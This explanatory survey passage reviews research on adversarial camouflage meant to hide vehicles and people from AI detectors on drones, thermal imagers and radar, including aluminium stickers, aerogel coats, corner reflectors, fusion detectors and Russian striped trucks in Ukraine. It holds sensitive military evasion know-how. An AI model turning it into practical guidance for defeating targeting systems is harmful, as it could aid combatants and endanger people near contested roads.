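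All these patches were white-box, but the experiment also provides limited evidence about transfer. Some of the test photographs showed people in adversarial shirts designed to defeat older detectors, and the shirts gave almost no protection against current models. Before Liang and colleagues added their own patches, nine of the 11 models found every one of these people, and the other two found at least 95% of them. However, there were only 41 such photographs, and the experiment did not check whether the shirts still worked against their original targets in them.

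*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with a texture. The texture disturbs the model's internal representation of the image instead of particular words in its answer, so that one texture can affect several tasks. A random texture also changed this representation considerably, so tests of this kind of attack need a control pattern as much as tests of the others do.

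### When software combines several frames

A drone records video, so the chance of an alarm also depends on how the software combines frames. Suppose a texture leaves a 10% chance of detection in each frame, and detections are independent across frames. If the software raises an alarm after any detection, it has a 65% chance of doing so within ten frames. If a tracker, which links detections over time, requires at least three detections in five frames, the chance of an alarm in any given group of five is below 1%.

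Neighbouring frames in real video look almost the same, so their results are not independent. A texture that works in one frame will probably work in the next, until the drone reaches an angle from which it fails. A miss rate averaged over separate pictures is therefore not enough to calculate the chance of escaping a tracker.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses a fixed pattern to shift the position that driving software reports for a car over three consecutive frames, which could make the software infer a false path. The pattern still worked after the researchers adapted it to other types of vehicle, but it transferred poorly between detectors. The largest shift in the last frame on an unfamiliar detector was 0.13 metres. The attack moves the car's bounding box without removing it, so it would not hide a vehicle even if it transferred well.

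### What could a designer know about the enemy's detector?

If soldiers captured a drone and engineers recovered its detector's weights, the designer could optimize the texture directly against that detector. In white-box experiments, the closest evidence for this case, the effect was very strong on Dimitriu and colleagues' simulated truck but much less reliable outdoors with Du and colleagues' roof patches. The advantage could also disappear with the opponent's next software update.

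More likely, the designer knows or guesses which public model the opponent started from but does not have the version fine-tuned on military pictures. The closest test is in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, where a patch optimized on YOLOv2 reduced AP to 7.5% on a retrained copy of YOLOv2 with different weights. That is encouraging for the designer, but the test was digital and used people, a class both versions had been trained to detect. Fine-tuning for military use would add new classes, such as particular tanks, and perhaps photographs of vehicles under nets.

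The published experiments each cover part of this problem. Dimitriu and colleagues textured a military truck but used detectors trained on COCO. Stein and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on military vehicles but did not test adversarial textures. Adhikari and colleagues wanted to hide large military assets from drones but tested on aircraft. Testing textured tanks against a detector like Stein's would show whether fine-tuning removes the texture's effect.

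If the designer knows only that the enemy uses an ordinary colour camera, the closest evidence comes from black-box tests on dissimilar detectors. Liu and colleagues' results are at the optimistic end of the range, with a success rate of about 70% even on a scale model. Di and colleagues' results are at the other end, where the texture on a full-size car had little clear effect on most of six detectors it was not optimized against. The real car and the shirts deserve more weight because they are physical objects, although both used older designs. An army in this position should not count on a large effect.

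### Why ten versions of YOLO are not ten independent tests

Many papers support a claim of transfer by testing several versions of YOLO. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports excellent transfer among them and attributes it to shared architectural features, though its patches also transferred between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The camouflage-coloured patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* also worked across YOLO versions. Transfer among YOLO versions is useful if the enemy uses YOLO, but it is much weaker evidence that a texture will work against an unknown system than the number of detectors tested suggests.

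If the results on *n* detectors have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, their mean is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. Ten versions with a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure, are worth about 1.2 independent detectors. The formula also assumes that the enemy's detector comes from the same population as those tested. If the enemy uses a different kind of network, even a thousand versions of YOLO could give the wrong answer.

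Bayer and colleagues made 280 patches, ten for each of 28 networks. The networks were all from the YOLO family except the RT-DETR ones. Patches optimized on RT-DETR transferred poorly to the YOLO networks, and RT-DETR was more resistant to patches optimized on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8.

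## Does the texture survive a change of sensor band?

A texture designed for a colour camera usually does little against a thermal imager or a radar, because most of the pattern does not appear in their images. Designers can build separate patterns for the thermal bands, and one of these has hidden real cars from a thermal detector at short range. The published patterns for imaging radar exist only in simulation.

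### What remains of a painted pattern

Green and brown paint can both have an emissivity of about 0.95. If the panel beneath them is at a uniform temperature, a thermal camera records the same brightness for both, and the border between them disappears. *AdvDyn* (2026) therefore calls visible-light methods ineffective against thermal sensors. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) adds that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce a visible texture. X-band radar waves pass through a thin coat of ordinary paint and reflect off the metal below, so the echo depends on the vehicle's shape and conductivity.

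Sunshine can make a painted pattern visible in the thermal bands, because dark paint absorbs more sunlight and becomes warmer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, estimate the surface temperature as

*T* = (*αG* / (*εσ*) + *T*ₐᵢᵣ⁴)^(1/4),

where *α* is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, *G* is the strength of the sunlight, *ε* is the emissivity, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *T*ₐᵢᵣ is the air temperature in kelvin. They give *α* as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. In sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, with air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula gives 110 °C for black and 47 °C for white.

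Real surfaces stay much cooler than the formula predicts, because it ignores the heat that the air and the material underneath carry away. It still correctly predicts that black gets hotter than white. At night *G* is zero, so both colours settle at the air temperature and the pattern disappears. Long and colleagues printed their patterns on foam boards, which insulate the printed surface. Thick steel armour would conduct much of the heat away and probably even out the temperature differences between colours.

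### One pattern in three sets of video

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of TNO tested patterns across bands on military vehicles. They used existing videos of nine vehicles, among them a T-72 tank, a self-propelled howitzer and a pickup truck. Each vehicle drove in a circle 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the cameras. The videos included daytime footage in visible light and both daytime and night-time footage in mid-wave infrared.

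The researchers trained a separate YOLOv3 detector on each of the three sets and optimized a pattern against it, using only two of the vehicles. Software overlaid the pattern on the whole image, including the background. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, so a person would hardly notice it. To use it, an attacker would have to break into the camera or its data stream.

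The table gives the average percentage by which each pattern lowered mAP. Where a pattern was tested on the video type it was made for, the figure covers the seven vehicles not used in the optimization.

| Pattern optimized on | Visible, day | Mid-wave, day | Mid-wave, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, day | 75 | 7 | 2 |
| Mid-wave, day | 29 | 97 | 39 |
| Mid-wave, night | 18 | 42 | 87 |

The visible-light pattern lost nearly all its effect in the infrared. But each set of video had its own detector, so the band and the detector changed together. The daytime infrared pattern's effect fell from 97% to 39% on night-time infrared video, which had the same band but a different detector and lighting. In visible light it fell only ten points further, to 29%. Much of the loss may therefore come from the change of detector. Van Lier and colleagues did not test the visible-light pattern on a second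 visible-light detector, so their results do not show how much of its loss came from the same cause.

The test also favored the patterns, because software inserted the visible-light pattern into the infrared pictures at full strength. A pattern in ordinary paint would barely have appeared there. The 7% and 2% therefore describe only how well a pattern confuses another band's detector once it appears in the picture.

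### Aluminium film on two real cars

Patterns for thermal cameras need materials that change the surface's emissivity or its temperature. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick. It reports an emissivity of about 0.1 for the film and about 0.8 for the car's surface, so the film looks cold in a thermal image even though it is as warm as the panel beneath it.

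They built a 3D model of a Mercedes-Benz A200L from thermal photographs and optimized the outlines and positions of five stickers for its doors, roof, bonnet and rear. The detector was a Faster R-CNN that they had fine-tuned on thermal street scenes. They cut out the stickers and put them on two real cars, one black and one white. They filmed the cars from many angles in outdoor and underground car parks, on a sunny day of about 25 °C, and collected 3,688 pictures. As a control, they used stickers cut in random shapes. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector missed the car.

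| Test | No stickers | Random shapes | Optimized shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, engine running | 0.7 | 6.2 | 91.5 |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.9 | 5.7 | 88.4 |
| 1:24 model, heated with water | 19.1 | 35.4 | 84.9 |

No visible-light texture in the full-size tests described earlier came close to this. The printed wrap on the Peugeot raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 13 percentage points. The optimized stickers raised Faster R-CNN's by 91, and random shapes account for only 6 of those points. The comparison favours the stickers, because Zhu and colleagues optimized them for the car model and detector used in the test, while the Peugeot's texture came from a different car and detector. Thermal images also contain no colour and little fine detail, so a few large cold patches may remove a greater share of the information the detector uses.

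In simulation, the stickers also defeated six other detectors in 73% to 96% of cases, compared with 17% to 50% for random shapes. The physical test used only the original detector. The simulated camera was never more than 8 metres from the car, so the result is weak evidence about surveillance from a kilometre away.

The film also works only if the car and whatever the film reflects differ in temperature. Film on a side panel at 310 K that reflects trees at 290 K would look about 14 K colder than the surrounding paint, by the apparent-temperature formula given earlier. If the panel cooled to 290 K, that difference would be zero. The stickers were hardly less effective after an hour with the engine off, but that test took place on a warm, sunny day. A vehicle parked overnight among trees would be a harder test.

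Bare aluminium also shines in visible light, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the stickers against visible-light detectors. Ordinary camouflage paint over the film would dull the shine but raise the emissivity, which would erase the thermal pattern. An army would need a coating that looks matt and green but keeps emissivity low.

### Insulation under a coat

Insulation changes the surface temperature instead of the emissivity. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a coat with 36 squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, fixed inside it. The squares, each 6 centimetres wide, kept body heat from reaching the cloth and appeared as dark patches in a thermal image, while the coat looked ordinary to the eye. The optimizer controlled only the position and angle of each square.

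Eight volunteers wore the optimized coat, an ordinary coat and a coat with 36 randomly placed squares. With the camera 3 to 7 metres away, YOLOv9 missed the wearers of the optimized coat in 80% of the indoor pictures and 77% of the outdoor ones, compared with 27% and 23% for the random layout. These two coats used the same number of squares of the same material, so this is one of the cleaner physical measurements of what optimization adds. Above about 30 °C, the squares became nearly as warm as the body and the pattern faded.

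More insulation did not always help. In simulation, success rose from 22% with six squares to 86% with 36, then fell slightly to 84% with 60. The researchers had also found earlier that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. A uniformly cool coat probably still leaves a person-shaped outline, with a warm face and hands. A partly insulated tank could confuse a network and still look strikingly warm to anyone with a thermal sight, unlike a vehicle that matches its background's temperature.

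### One patch for visible and thermal cameras

Long and colleagues tried to make one pattern work in both visible and thermal images by using the heating effect of sunlight. They photographed printed colour charts with a visible and a thermal camera at the same time, and trained a small network to predict each colour's thermal brightness. The optimizer could then calculate how changing a colour would affect both images.

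In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) instead choose from a library of about 20 materials, each with its own colour and emissivity. They arrange these in a circular or oval patch divided like a dartboard. Steel can't be changed gradually into ceramic, so gradients are of little use. They therefore use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs.

Both papers tested their patches digitally on aerial images of vehicles, with the patch covering at most 30% of each vehicle's bounding box. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one dataset of paired visible and infrared images. The visible-only patch is an older design.

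| Patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.2 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| Optimized for visible light only | 33.3 | 29.5 | 21.8 | 26.6 |
| Long and colleagues | 70.4 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | 72.5 | 77.7 | 81.7 | 64.1 |

This is the most direct recent measurement of how a second sensor band affects a visible-light pattern's performance. The visible-only patch did better than a random one but succeeded less than half as often as either joint design. It also uses an older method, so some of the gap may reflect better optimization in the joint designs.

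A second comparison by Long and colleagues avoids that problem by removing only the link between colour and heat from their own method. Against YOLOv5, success in the infrared fell from 74% to 21%. It also fell in visible light, from 69% to 41%, which is odd because predicting a colour's temperature should make no difference to a visible-light camera. The visible and infrared parts of the optimization evidently affected each other, so physics alone does not explain the infrared loss.

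Long and colleagues built their patch as a foam board 1.2 metres wide, laid it on car roofs and filmed it from drones with visible and thermal cameras. They report that it worked from about 10 to 100 metres, but they give no success rates for that range and no comparison with a control board. Their main success rates come from edited pictures.

Huang and colleagues simulated their patch but did not build it. In simulated snow, desert and city night scenes, it succeeded in 54% to 59% of cases, while a random patch almost never did. They argue that a change in air temperature brightens or darkens the whole patch but preserves the contrast between materials. This is true in their formula because it counts only the radiation a surface emits. If reflected radiation is included, all the materials look alike when the vehicle and its surroundings are at the same temperature. They acknowledge the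 reflections and assume that the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings, which is more likely to hold for a car in traffic than for a tank parked overnight.

### Patterns for imaging radar

A designer has to change the radar echo to affect the image. Most proposals use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles that send a radar wave back towards its source. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) say in *SAIPAS* that optical attacks cannot be applied directly to radar because the sensing physics is different, and that nobody had yet physically demonstrated such an attack on an imaging radar.

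Their own work is also a simulation. They took real radar images of military vehicles from MSTAR, a standard collection, and computed the echo that four reflectors with 30-centimetre edges would add if placed on and around each vehicle. The optimizer chose the reflectors' positions and angles so that the set would work from any direction. The target was AConvNet, a network that classifies the vehicle in a radar image and had 99.6% accuracy without the reflectors.

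With the optimized reflectors, AConvNet mislabelled 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Randomly placed reflectors that also covered all four directions caused only 7.4% to be mislabelled, so the layout mattered far more than the presence of bright spots. Eight optimized reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. Layouts optimized against AConvNet also fooled AlexNet in 76.9% of cases, but MobileNetV2 was harder to fool with every layout.

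AConvNet only chooses a name for a vehicle that something else has already found. For finding it, the reflectors are likely to be a handicap. If the plates are triangular, a reflector with edges of length *a* has a maximum radar cross-section of

4π*a*⁴ / (3*λ*²),

which is about 35 square metres at the simulated wavelength *λ* of 3.1 centimetres. Four of them could turn a howitzer into a truck on the enemy's screen while drawing attention to it. Any reflectors on the ground would also stay behind when the vehicle moved.

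### How detectors combine sensors

Software can combine a visible and a thermal picture at several stages. Early fusion merges the pictures before the network processes them, and middle fusion merges the features the network has extracted from each. Late fusion merges the two lists of detections. An operator can also run a separate detector on each picture and respond to a detection from either.

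Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested all four arrangements with real clothes. They divided a shirt and trousers into squares 25 millimetres wide, using printed fabric for the visible pattern and aluminium film for the thermal one. Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from the cameras. The table gives the percentage of people each detector missed.

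| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Middle fusion | 19.6 | 21.5 | 76.5 |
| Late fusion | 15.3 | 15.3 | 79.2 |
| Separate, visible | 9.4 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| Separate, thermal | 11.6 | 9.7 | 64.4 |

Adding a thermal camera therefore does not by itself defeat an adversarial pattern if the designer planned for both bands. The random pattern made almost no difference, so nearly all the effect came from optimization. The separate detectors were the hardest to fool. Their individual rates imply that both missed the same person in between 26% and 61% of cases. An operator who responded to either alarm would have missed only those people.

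Patterns made for one kind of fusion did not always work against another. In simulation, patterns optimized against a single fused detector defeated a separate pair of YOLOv11 detectors in at most 1% of cases. The same patterns defeated a separate pair of Deformable DETR detectors in 49% to 92% of cases, so the network mattered at least as much as the arrangement. A pattern optimized against all four arrangements at once defeated the YOLOv11 pair 96% of the time.

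Researchers disagree about how much sensor fusion protects against an attack on one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that networks combining a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, resisted such attacks better than single-sensor networks. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that a network combining visible and thermal images remained vulnerable even to an attack on only one of its inputs. That network labelled each pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects, and the attack changed the digital image directly. If a fused network has learned to rely mainly on colour, a thermal input may not protect it.

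Fusion can also introduce its own weakness. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a patch that shifts the infrared evidence for an object away from its visible position. Current fusion detectors rely on the two lining up and are highly vulnerable when they don't.

Radar has received less attention. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, describes itself as the first systematic test of such systems. It tests five fusion methods against simulated attacks, eight on the camera and three on the radar. The data come from driving, where the radar returns a sparse set of points rather than the images a surveillance radar produces.

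### A texture in one band against a net in several

Suppose a camera, a thermal imager and a radar have chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of detecting a vehicle, and their misses are independent. The chance that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

If a texture lowers only the camera's chance, from *p*₁ to *q*₁, the overall chance falls by

(*p*₁ − *q*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃).

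So the texture helps only when the thermal imager and the radar both miss the vehicle. In the invented example below, the camera has an 80% chance of detecting a bare vehicle, the thermal imager 70% and the radar 50%. A multispectral net lowers these chances to 50%, 40% and 30%. The texture lowers the camera's chance to 20% with or without the net, which is optimistic unless the pattern is on the outside of the net.

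| Concealment | Any one sensor detects it | At least two detect it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 75% |
| Texture | 88% | 45% |
| Net | 79% | 35% |
| Net and texture | 66% | 21% |

On the bare vehicle, the texture lowers the chance of detection by the camera by 60 percentage points, but the chance of detection by any sensor by only 9. The net lowers the overall chance more, even though its reduction in each band is smaller. When the texture is added to a netted vehicle, it lowers the camera's chance of detection by only 30 points but the overall chance by 13, because the other two sensors now miss more often. A visible-light texture may therefore be worth more to an army that already controls heat and radar signatures than to one that wants to use it instead of nets.

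The result depends on the enemy's alarm rule. If the software avoids false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree, the texture alone cuts detection from 75% to 45%. In practice, misses are not independent, since trees or distance can hide a vehicle from several sensors at once. The Fuzhou group's drone test used a mixture of the two rules.

The designer of a net also doesn't need to know which detector the enemy uses. The net weakens the thermal and radar signals before any software receives the image, so the reduction is the same for YOLO, an unpublished network or a soldier at a screen. The vehicle can still be detected, because a hot exhaust may show through the net. In ordinary colour photographs, the covers sold as multispectral were the least effective against TNO's detector.

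Thermal and radar patterns combine badly with a net laid over them. The aluminium stickers depend on strong contrast across the hull, which the net is designed to suppress. The net samples measured in Belgium would reduce the 14 K difference calculated for a sticker on a warm side panel to between about 1.6 and 3 K. The better net in the Swedish field test would cut the echo from corner reflectors under it by more than nine-tenths. To keep such a pattern working, a designer would have to build it into the net's outer surface, where the film or reflectors would add back some of the contrast the net removes.

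## Do human observers and retrained detectors cancel the benefit?

A pattern that hides a vehicle from a detector may make the vehicle easier for people to see, and it may work only until the enemy retrains the detector. Both problems apply to the bold white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in the war in Ukraine in 2026.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

From late May 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted in high-contrast patterns. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes zebra-like stripes on some trucks and leaf-like swirls on others, in white over dark green or possibly black. The paint covers most outside surfaces, including the wheels and tyres, which designers of adversarial textures usually leave bare. The number of painted trucks is not known, and *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage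 on KamAZ Trucks* (SOFX, 2026) gives the location of one photographed truck as unknown.

Bloggers and outside experts infer that the paint is meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. The timing fits, because according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a U.S.-made attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000.

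Whether the striped paint works is unknown. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, quotes a Russian blogger who doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms but thought only combat could settle the question. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology platform, told RFE/RL that Ukrainian developers kept adapting to new Russian camouflage, but declined to give specifics. As of early December 2026, no public figures appear to compare how often drones find or hit striped and ordinary trucks.

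There is also no sign that anybody optimized the patterns against a detector. Newdick calls them "extemporized". They are therefore closer to the control patterns in the experiments than to adversarial textures.

Todd Humphreys, who studies AI and aerospace at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks such paint can work without optimization. He told RFE/RL that it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the network learned from. In the same article, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy says that patterns missing from a drone's training data would "certainly" affect its detector. He expects detectors to have learned cues such as forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol on Russian vehicles.

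Experiments with unoptimized patterns support a weaker version of this argument. Random pixels had little effect on Dimitriu and colleagues' simulated army truck, and random squares made one detector find Liu, Yan and colleagues' model car more often. Those detectors were trained on everyday photographs, which show vehicles in many colours. A detector trained only on green Russian trucks might depend much more on the trucks' paint, so stripes could have a larger effect in Ukraine than in these tests.

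The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle made a ship's course and speed harder for a submarine crew to judge, which made the ship harder to hit but didn't hide it. The striped trucks depend instead on not being recognized, because a drone that has recognized a truck can correct its aim all the way to the target.

### Tyres on bombers

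Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, images showed car tyres laid across the wings of parked bombers. The War Zone, the publication Newdick writes for, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with stored images of the target.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said in a discussion of AI that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on top of its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of the theory. Moore's remark is good evidence that a senior official considered the method effective against some models, but she gave no detection rates, and it does not establish that the tyres saved any aircraft.

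The task was also easier for the tyres than for the stripes, because a missile that selects its own target has no operator who could easily recognise the bomber under the tyres.

### When a person is also watching

Humphreys acknowledges that people can easily see through the disguise. Newdick argues that the paint is far more conspicuous than ordinary paint, so it has value only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera.

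How much this matters depends on how closely the operator watches the video. Let *f* be the chance that the software flags the truck and *h* the chance that an operator notices a truck that the software has missed. If the operator confirms every correct alarm, the chance that they find the truck is

*P* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*h*.

In the invented example below, stripes lower *f* from 80% to 30% but make the truck easier for a person to spot.

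| How closely the operator watches | *h*, ordinary paint | *h*, stripes | Truck found, ordinary paint | Truck found, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at alarms | 0% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Glances at the video | 10% | 40% | 82% | 58% |
| Watches closely | 50% | 90% | 90% | 93% |

The stripes help a great deal when the operator looks only at alarms, but make things slightly worse when the operator watches closely. An adversarial texture in vivid colours would have the same weakness.

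Ukrainian practice in 2026 seems to have fallen somewhere between these cases. Brave1 says that a human always authorizes strikes. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026) reported that remote human operators still flew battlefield drones, and that AI would soon take on more of the work. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator selects an object that AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it. One person could therefore oversee several drones, but each added drone would leave less time to look at each video, so a truck would benefit more if the AI failed to flag it.

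It is less clear that the paint would help once the operator has selected the truck. The drone's software must then follow the truck from frame to frame, and strong contrast may make that easier. A Russian blogger described the paint as a defence against the Hornet's guidance in the last part of its flight, while Newdick assumes it is meant to counter the earlier search.

Many drones also carry thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organization Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on heat.

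### Finding the pattern instead of the vehicle

A drone's detector could also learn to treat the stripes as a sign of a hostile vehicle. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

Van Etten (2022) tested this idea with adversarial patches in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. He first pasted ten published patches onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 new images, the detector achieved an F1 score of 0.999. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score near 1 means that the detector found nearly every patch and raised almost no false alarms.

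That was an easy test, because the detector had seen all ten patches in training. Van Etten then made 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs. Some were partly transparent, to make them less obvious. He trained a patch detector on ten of the 24 and tested it on all of them. The table gives average F1 scores, with separate figures for the two patches that escaped detection.

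| Patches | Vehicle detector | Patch detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | |
| Ten used to train the patch detector | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Twelve others | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Two black-and-white patches | 0.25 and 0.38 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

The patches weakened the vehicle detector, but most exposed the vehicle to the patch detector. If an analyst had run both detectors, only four of the 24 patches would have kept both scores below 0.55, the score for vehicles without a patch. Larger and more opaque patches weakened the vehicle detector more but were also easier to detect.

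Van Etten reports that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide. This overstates the difference, because the vehicle detector also had to distinguish between vehicle types, such as vans and trucks, while the patch detector only had to find a patch. The vehicle detector scored 0.72 for cars, slightly above the patch detector's overall average of 0.68.

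The 2022 study is also old by the standards of this field, and it used patches pasted on by software rather than textures that cover a whole vehicle. But any texture with a distinctive look still has the same basic problem. Van Etten concluded in an earlier blog post, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, that if the patches are easy to find, it hardly matters whether they confuse the aircraft detector.

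### Patterns for both the eye and the machine

Several groups have tried to fool detectors without attracting human attention. The simplest way is to use duller colours, but this removed most of the advantage that Adhikari and colleagues' small aircraft patch had over random noise.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, built camouflage colours into the optimization for clothes worn by people seen from drones. With *λ* as a weight, they minimize

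*L* = *L*_det + *λ*(*L*_colour + *L*_pattern).

The first term measures how well any confident "person" box overlaps the wearer. The second penalizes departures from a list of military colours such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. The third keeps the contrast between neighbouring areas close to a chosen level at several scales, because good camouflage tends to be irregular without being too bold.

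In digital tests, the pattern optimized against Faster R-CNN made that detector miss the person in 93% of cases. On seven other detectors, the rate ranged from 40% for YOLOv3 to 96% for Mask R-CNN and FCOS. The pattern optimized against YOLOv8 did worse, succeeding in 67% of cases on YOLOv8 itself and in only 14% on YOLOv9. UV-Attack, an older method without the military colours, did better than this pattern on five of the seven other detectors. Yan and colleagues also printed the Faster R-CNN pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer from a drone. They report that it still worked as the person's pose, the viewing angle and the distance changed.

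The colour and pattern terms raised a computed measure of similarity to the surroundings from 64% to 75%. Yan and colleagues did not ask people to look for the wearer, so it is uncertain whether this difference would delay a human observer. They also did not report the success rate without those terms, which would show how much the more natural appearance reduces evasion.

The optimization also covered only camera positions 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which is a narrow range for a drone. At 18 degrees, a drone flying at 100 metres would be about 308 metres away along the ground. From directly overhead, which the optimization did not cover, a drone would see mainly a person's head and shoulders or a vehicle's roof.

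Researchers at Tsinghua and Peking Universities used OLED screens instead of printed cloth in CephCam, a system that imitates how octopuses and cuttlefish change colour. A camera records the surroundings, and software picks out the main colours and computes a pattern that matches them and lowers detectors' scores. The screens display the pattern, and the system can replace it when the surroundings change. Antipov (2026) reports on the study, which *Nature Communications* published on 26 October 2026, in *Невидим для человека и для ИИ* ("Invisible to humans and to AI").

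In digital tests with cars in six kinds of surroundings, including forest, desert, snow and night scenes, CephCam made the cars harder to detect than the other methods did. Copying the background's colours helped hide the cars from people but did not reliably hide them from neural networks.

Unlike Yan and colleagues, the Chinese group tested human observers. They had 107 volunteers rate on a seven-point scale how well cars blended into their surroundings, and another 112 search for the cars in pictures. The searchers found fewer cars and took longer when the cars had CephCam patterns than when they had the strongest alternatives tested. This is the best evidence here that one pattern can work against both people and detectors. As with other textures, a pattern optimized against one network did worse against others, and optimizing against several networks together reduced the problem.

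The screens make the vehicle much more complicated. The physical prototype is a 1:12 model of a Land Rover with three screens on its bonnet, doors and roof, and it exchanges data with a server that has ten graphics cards. Covering the same share of a real Land Rover would take 144 times the screen area. The screens would need power and protection from mud and impact, and their heat could add to the vehicle's thermal signature. If the vehicle depended on a distant server, it might also have to transmit radio signals, which an enemy could detect.

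Another way is to show the pattern only when needed. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that does this with heaters and dyes that change colour with temperature, because conspicuous patches are difficult to use in practice. A truck with such a coating could show ordinary colours around people and switch to the adversarial pattern when a drone is overhead. But its crew would first have to know that the drone was there, and whether software or a person was watching.

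Duller patches lose much of their effect on the detector, and screens and heaters are more complicated than paint. The striped trucks, by contrast, are cheap and quick to paint, but the stripes are not meant to hide them from people.

### Repainting trucks and retraining detectors

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to be useful only briefly. He told RFE/RL that Ukraine would have to retrain its detector on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and start the cycle again. Recent photographs show swirls instead of stripes, which may mean this is happening, although different workshops could have painted different patterns.

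The two sides do not pay the same price for each round. Once developers have retrained and tested a detector, they can copy it to every compatible drone at almost no cost. An army has to repaint each truck separately. Suppose it has *N* trucks and paints *v* of them a day, and the enemy's new software is ready *D* days after the first painted truck appears. If each truck goes into service as soon as it is painted, the total protection, in truck-days, is

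*vD*²/2 if painting is still under way, and *N*(*D* − *N*/(2*v*)) if it has finished.

The next table uses an invented fleet of 1,000 trucks.

| New software ready after | Protection at 20 trucks a day | Protection at 100 trucks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1,000 truck-days | 5,000 truck-days |
| 30 days | 9,000 truck-days | 25,000 truck-days |
| 100 days | 75,000 truck-days | 95,000 truck-days |

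If the enemy needs only ten days to retrain its detector, an army that paints 20 trucks a day gets an average of one day of protection per truck in the fleet. If it kept the painted trucks out of sight until the whole fleet was ready, each truck would get ten days. Pictures of the Russian trucks, by contrast, were on Telegram within days of the first reports.

The calculation assumes that the pattern does no harm after the software update. If the new detector has learned to recognize stripes, every striped truck is easier to detect than one in ordinary paint until somebody repaints it. Repainting them all at 20 trucks a day would take 50 days.

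Optimized textures are particularly slow to apply. Computing one can take less than a day, but the pattern then has to fit the vehicle accurately, and wrapping the one Peugeot in Di and colleagues' study took about a week. Soldiers could paint stripes by hand much faster, but without the gain from optimization.

Developers may also need less time than Humphreys's estimate of thousands of images suggests, because not all the images have to be real. Stein and colleagues showed this by retraining with edited pictures. Stripes should be easier to imitate than nets or branches. With a few clear photographs of a truck, developers could copy its pattern onto a 3D model and render it from any angle, using the same kind of software that designers use to make adversarial textures. They would still have to test the new detector and load it onto the drones.

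Retraining can also cause new mistakes. Marijan warns in the France 24 article that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which should not also classify school buses as targets. This matters in Ukraine because the drones target trucks on roads that civilians also use.

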